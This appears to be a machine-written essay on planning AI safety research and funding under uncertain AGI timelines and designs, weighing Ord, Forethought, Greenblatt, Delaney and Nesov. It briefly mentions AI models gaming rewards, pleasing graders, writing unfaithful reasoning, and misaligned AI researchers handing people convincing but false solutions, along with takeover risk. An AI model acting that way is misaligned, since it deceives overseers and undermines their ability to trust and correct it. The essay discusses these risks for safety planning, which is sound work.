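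The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. A false alarm moves money away from scaling while it is still working. A late alarm leaves money in scaling after it has stopped. If a false alarm costs F and a late one costs L, a funder should act when the probability of a stall is higher than:

F / (F + L)

A false alarm might leave a public funder with a few disappointing grants, while a late one could mean losing years of preparation. If the late alarm is four times as harmful, the funder should act once the probability that the alarm is correct reaches 20%. A frontier lab that moves its chips away from scaling too soon could lose its customers to a rival. If that makes a false alarm three times as harmful as a late one, the lab should wait until the probability reaches 75%.

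These harms are easy to misjudge. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem in preparing for AGI. Too little preparation causes vivid harm that is easy to blame on someone, while the harm from too much is spread out and hard to see, since nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. Taken to an extreme, this asymmetry could justify almost any amount of precaution. A funder who remembers only the alarms that came too late would likewise set the threshold too low and keep abandoning methods that work.

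The same evidence can therefore justify action by one organization but not another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that scaling has stalled, and a test detects 80% of stalls but gives a false alarm 10% of the time when scaling hasn't stalled. If the test sounds an alarm, the probability of a stall rises to 47%, which is enough for the public funder to act but not for the lab. If a second, independent test also sounds an alarm, the probability rises to 88%, and the lab should act too. Waiting for both alarms cuts the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, but the lab will miss 36% of real stalls instead of 20%.

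## Safety research when the date and the design are unknown

Safety researchers have to choose projects without knowing when AGI will come or how much it will resemble today's models. Much of their research aims to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. A central part of it is alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. A company that spends too much on scaling can move its money later, but safety researchers may not get the chance to change course, because AGI could arrive before their work is ready or in a form that their work doesn't fit.

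### Four combinations of date and design

| | AGI resembles today's models | AGI has a different design |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes soon | Monitoring AI agents, testing models for deception, safety plans that use existing techniques | Theory that AI researchers could finish, safety tests of new designs while they are still small |
| AGI comes late | Training new researchers, better tools for reading a network's inner workings | A theory of how goal-seeking systems behave, designs with stronger safety guarantees |

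The likely design of AGI depends on when it arrives. In the earlier illustration of a missing idea, which gave current methods an even chance of being enough, AGI has a 74% chance of using current methods if it arrives within five years, but only a 29% chance if it arrives later. Even 29% is probably too high, because developers might switch to a better design even if current methods would have worked. So only people preparing for an early AGI can plan mostly around today's models.

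Some work is useful in all four cases. Good computer security makes any AI system harder to steal, and countries need ways to verify compliance with an agreement whatever kind of AI it covers. Researchers can also move from one problem to another, but a tool for interpreting one kind of network is much harder to reuse.

### What survives a change of design

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) made an early argument for spreading safety research across different assumptions about design. If future AI uses algorithms similar to today's, it will probably share some of their safety problems, so researchers can learn a lot by testing current systems. If the algorithms are different, researchers have more reason to work from first principles or to ask which other designs would be safe.

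Since nobody knows which assumption is right, Krakovna valued research that covers a reasonable possibility other groups have neglected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for abstract theory, was controversial, but Krakovna thought it was useful because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. She also listed possibilities that too few people were studying, including AI that is only moderately similar to current systems, less popular learning algorithms, and systems made of separately trained parts that check one another.

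Krakovna's example of a recent advance was AlphaGo, which played a board game, but language models have since become the leading candidates for AGI. At least two safety ideas still apply after this change of design. Krakovna expected more capable reinforcement learning agents to find cleverer ways of gaming their rewards, and language models now learn to please their graders. She also mentioned a method that used human feedback to teach an AI system to do a backflip, and developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

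It is easy to pick successes in hindsight, so these examples don't show that most safety research would survive another change. Both ideas concern reinforcement learning, which developers kept using when they switched to language models. Whether other work survives will depend on which features of today's systems it relies on:

| Safety work | What it relies on | Effect of a new design |
|---|---|---|
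| Reading a model's chain of thought | Reasoning in human language | Fails if the system plans with abstract states, as LeCun's does |
| Preventing AI from gaming its rewards | Training by reward | Matters even more for agents that learn mainly from experience |
| Testing a model before release | Weights that stay fixed afterward | Testers have to repeat the work if the system keeps learning |
| Reading a network's inner workings | A familiar kind of network | Some methods may carry over to JEPA, which also uses transformers |
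| Limiting what a system can access | Control over its surroundings | Carries over to almost any design |

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is much more pessimistic. It argues that people originally worried about AI agents that model the world and pursue goals as humans do, but with inhuman values and far more processing power. Experiments on language models are informative about such agents only if the two work in similar ways, which researchers often assume without evidence. The argument is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra can build a model of an unfamiliar game and plan with it, because today's systems have come closer to those agents.

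In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them agree that the design could change, he says, but answer every other question as if it won't. Byrnes is a critic of this view, and his guess is about what people expect, which may differ from what they work on. But if safety work were split 95 to 5 between today's design and others, the logarithmic rule for dividing research would support that split only if today's design had a 95% chance of lasting. Surveys suggest that AI researchers are much less confident than that.

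### How leverage changes with the date

A timeline's leverage is the expected effect of a unit of effort if that timeline is correct. A timeline deserves attention in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage, so an unlikely timeline can still deserve a lot of work if its leverage is high.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI:

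| Date | What the world would probably be like |
|---|---|
| End of 2027 | One of today's leading American companies gets there first, and AI then improves very quickly through better software. Governments have prepared little. Safety groups have more money than they can spend well. |
| End of 2035 | The US probably still leads, but other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. People have had a decade to get used to AI. |
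| End of 2045 | China and the US are about equally likely to lead. AI improves more slowly after automation, so safety researchers may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labor. |

The analysis separates work against takeover from work that would make a future without takeover better, such as preventing a coup that uses AI. The value of each kind is a product:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

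value of improving the future = improvement without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

People who argue for focusing on short timelines often look only at how much they can reduce the risk. They point out that risk is higher on short timelines and that fewer people will have had time to work on it. But preventing a takeover does less good if a small group then seizes power or a war ruins the future anyway. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of avoiding four such problems, assuming that AI doesn't take over:

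| Chance (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Enough people with power have good starting values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| People reflect well and can bargain with those who disagree | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
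| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

By both Taylor's and MacAskill's numbers, the future is worth most in the 2035 scenario, 29% more than in the 2027 scenario for Taylor and 54% more for MacAskill. If the two scenarios are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

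Forethought concludes that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if automation comes two to ten years after the analysis. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the earlier part of that range, because they can do a lot before other people arrive. Funders should focus on the later part, because they need time to find good projects and slower progress might let them pay for research by AIs that people can still control. Money and staff can also grow in the meantime. They would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035 at the 10% to 25% a year that the effective altruism community has historically achieved.

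Work to improve a future without takeover probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely on those timelines, so better institutions are less likely to be wasted. But today's safety community would probably have less influence over whoever is building AI by then. Taylor and MacAskill are also unsure whether the available improvements would be larger or smaller.

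These estimates are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the future look best on short timelines. Their estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mainly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. Their ratios between dates agree more closely, but they worked on the analysis together, so this agreement is weak evidence. The low value for 2045 depends heavily on a guess that extreme concentration of power would be about 50% likely if China gained a decisive advantage. Taylor's published inputs for 2045 also multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, perhaps because of rounding.

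The analysis also leaves out how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk equally in 2027 and 2035 but thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely. The 2027 scenario then deserves about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much weight, even though success in it would be worth less. After the forecasts of November 2026, that kind of difference in probability is easier to defend than it was in January.

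### The argument for putting early dates first

An opposing calculation gives the years before 2029 much more weight. It starts from Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, many of which may come after AI can automate its own research. It then assumes that, compared with a critical period from 2029 to 2036, work is three times as valuable if the period comes before 2029 and a third as valuable if it comes after 2036.

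| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The leverage adjustment can reverse a career decision. Suppose someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a policy degree that would make their work 40% more valuable from 2029 through 2036. Without the adjustment, they lose 15 points of impact while studying and gain 18 later, so the degree is worth it. With the adjustment, they lose 44 points and gain 17.

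The answer is very sensitive to the multiplier. The degree is not worthwhile if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as valuable as work in the next eight years. The factor of three comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, so it is little more than a guess. Using factors of 2 and 1/2 instead of 3 and 1/3 would lower the share before 2029 from 44% to 32%.

Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's argument for broad timelines but still thinks most people in the field should focus on short ones, partly because work for short timelines transfers better. A team that learns to monitor today's agents will still have useful skills if AGI takes another ten years, while a team planning for 2040 may guess wrong about the companies, governments and technology it will face. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones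 is easier than the reverse, because a late AGI leaves time to change course.

That is less true of work that has to happen in sequence. Nobody can build a large research community in the last six months, and some international agreements may take many rounds of negotiation. If everyone waits to start until there is proof that timelines are long, they will lose some of the extra time.

How dangerous AI is also affects which timelines deserve attention, as Delaney explains. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases. A little more effort then raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. If p is 50% on short timelines and 95% on long ones, extra work does about five times as much good on short timelines. If p is 5% on short timelines and 50% on long ones, it does about five times as much good on long ones.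 The same model could therefore lead an optimist to focus on short timelines and a pessimist to focus on long ones.

Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on short timelines are somewhat stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. He admits that choosing one date is a simplification, since a full calculation would include a project's effects under every timeline.

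### Ord's case for a portfolio

Ord mainly objects to planning as if one date were certain. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, he compares a government that picks its favorite forecast to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for better evidence doesn't work either, because the uncertainty may last until AI is already transforming the world.

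Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for AI arriving early, when the world is least ready, but he suspects that some people already working on AI safety are betting too heavily on early dates. By 2035 a burst bubble might have destroyed today's leading companies, China might have overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment might have made strict AI laws popular. Policies that seem impossible today could then become realistic, but only if someone had prepared them.

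Some of the most valuable projects also need years to grow. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord once had to ask a colleague to explain the idea of AI governance. About ten years later, the field had hundreds of specialists.

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of being late should count. If a project has probability q of arriving too late to matter, its expected value falls to 1 − q of what it would otherwise be. To match a project that pays off immediately, it must be this many times as valuable when it does arrive in time:

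1 / (1 − q)

Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and puts the chance that transformative AI arrives sooner at about 20%. A new book therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as the quick alternative. If that chance were 50%, the book would need to be twice as valuable, and at 80%, five times as valuable. People's best options are often several times better than their second best, so a long project can easily meet the first two thresholds.

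The calculation leaves out Greenblatt's other reasons for acting early. If work now is also three times as valuable because so few people are doing it, the break-even point at a 20% chance of being late rises from 1.25 to 3.75. Ord accepts that neglect can matter more than the risk of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

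Ord recommends that different people prepare for different AGI arrival dates. A safety researcher at a leading AI company can do a lot this year, while a student may have the most influence in the 2030s, so they should make different choices even if they agree about timelines. Similarly, a candidate for state office could be a good investment if AGI arrives in 2035 but nearly useless if it arrives in 2027. Each person can plan for one date as long as somebody checks that the whole community hasn't chosen the same one.

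### Whether learning from human text makes AI safer

The date also matters for safety because an early AGI is more likely to have learned from human writing. Forethought suggests that this might make today's approach unusually safe. Pretraining gives a model a detailed understanding of human values, so it may be relatively easy to train the model to act on them. A system that had learned only to win strategy games such as StarCraft would have to learn from scratch what people care about.

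Byrnes expects the design that eventually produces superintelligence to be much more dangerous than language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, such AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly and wouldn't care whether people lived or died. He is far more pessimistic than Taylor and MacAskill, but both views imply that replacing language models could increase the danger.

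Knowing what people value doesn't guarantee acting on it, since a skilled con artist also understands people. The advantage could also shrink even if the architecture stays the same, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning than in 2024. A model trained mostly through rewards may resemble the strategy-game player more than its design suggests.

A second advantage of language models is that people can often read their reasoning. Ord thinks giving this up for a modest gain in efficiency would be a terrible trade. But a written chain of thought helps only if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and developers could make it less accurate by training models to write reasoning that looks good.

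The alternatives described earlier would probably differ in safety. An agent like AlphaZero, which learns without human examples, lacks the advantages of learning from human conversation and reasoning in readable text. JEPA systems lack them too, but people give the robot versions an explicit goal, such as a photograph of the desired result. Whether that helps depends on how completely the goal describes what people want, since a robot could match the photograph and still break something outside the frame.

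A new design might at least come with some warning. A reply to Byrnes on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that even a very different kind of AI would probably take a while to pass through the human range of ability, and that developers might first combine a weak version of it with language models. The robot systems that already combine JEPA with language models fit the second prediction. Safety researchers could use the warning period to test which of their methods still worked, though they would have much less time than they have had with language models.

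### Developing a safer design in advance

If a company finds signs that its best model is dangerous, stopping is expensive unless it has something else to sell. A safer design that was nearly ready would make it easier to take those signs seriously. The history of explosives gives some reason to hope that such a design is possible. Early users often had to accept materials that blew up by accident, but chemists eventually found explosives that were both powerful and stable. AI developers might not get as many attempts, because an AI takeover could be impossible to reverse.

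Ord thinks a safer design could also help governments agree to delay superintelligence. He mentions Yoshua Bengio's search for approaches that offer better guarantees than adjustments to current models. A credible alternative would give governments something to wait for. If nobody has started work on one by the time they are willing to act, they may think they must either accept the risk or give up the benefits.

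The biggest practical obstacle to a safer design is competition. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on current methods, and a small team would have trouble matching the results in two or three years. Regulation could help a safer design that performs slightly worse, as it has with many other products, but it couldn't easily help one that performs much worse, especially if other countries didn't adopt the same rules.

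A safer design that performed well might speed up AGI, and companies could take the ideas that improve performance and leave out the parts that make the system safe. Some theorists therefore won't discuss practical versions of their ideas in public. Secrecy reduces this risk but makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes.

The project is worthwhile only if its expected reduction in risk is larger than the risk it adds:

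s × r > a × h

Whether a safety project reduces takeover risk overall depends on how likely developers are to adopt the safer design, how likely the research is to speed up AGI, and how much each outcome would change the risk. Suppose adoption would cut takeover risk by 10 percentage points and speeding up AGI would add 1 point. A project with a 5% chance of being adopted and a 20% chance of speeding up AGI would, on average, lower the risk by 0.5 points and add 0.2. If its chance of being adopted were only 1%, it would lower the risk by 0.1 points and still add 0.2, doing more harm than good.

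A design that performs better is more likely to be adopted, but also more likely to speed up AGI. Research on whether a new design can be controlled or inspected is less likely to speed up AGI than research on making it more capable, so safety researchers could study designs that other people are already building. For example, they could test how well existing monitoring tools work on JEPA before anyone spends billions on scaling it.

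### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that theoretical work that would take people decades to finish can still be worthwhile if AGI is only a few years away, because AI may be able to complete it. Even a very incomplete research agenda could guide what future AI systems work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which problems matter. The argument applies especially to theories of agents and decision-making, which have few immediate uses.

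AI's current skills give this plan some support, because models have been much better at proving theorems than at choosing research questions. If that gap lasts, people can contribute a lot by defining good questions precisely enough for AI to answer.

The plan also needs someone to assign the research to AIs. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that an agenda is unlikely to get any AI labor if the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, so theorists should put more effort into explaining why their work matters. John Wentworth answered that outside researchers can pay to use the same models, but Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep much more of their computing power for themselves once AI could do research. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Ajeya Cotra, noted that no company had promised to devote a specific share of its AI labor to safety during a period of rapid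 self-improvement.

Trusting the results is a harder problem, because misaligned AI systems doing the research might give people a convincing but false solution. Theoretical results are especially vulnerable when nobody can test them by experiment. Even after a computer has checked a proof, people have to decide whether its assumptions describe a real AI system. An agenda is therefore much safer to hand over to AI systems if people have also worked out how to recognize a correct answer.

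A commenter who writes as Charbel-Raphaël thought that short timelines would still make long-term theory about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory is time not spent monitoring current models, and a bad agenda could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. But even a tenth of the value changes Ord's calculation. If a project that comes too late keeps a share k of its value, its break-even advantage becomes:

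1 / (1 − q + k × q)

| Chance of arriving too late | Unfinished work is worthless | It keeps 10% of its value | It keeps 50% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.22 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.82 times | 1.33 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.57 times | 1.67 times |

Nesov's argument matters a great deal to someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive before safety research is finished, but only if AI researchers can use a large share of the unfinished work. It hardly matters to someone who expects the research to be finished in time.

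The prospect of AI help is also a reason to delay some projects. *You should delay engineering-heavy research* compares such projects to a space probe launched toward Alpha Centauri in 2025, which a faster probe launched in 2040 would probably overtake. A safety team that spends two years writing software by hand may finish after a team that waits for better AI and does the job in a month. Waiting makes less sense if the software would protect models already in use, or if the project depends on something AI can't speed up, such as a ten-year study or trust between governments.
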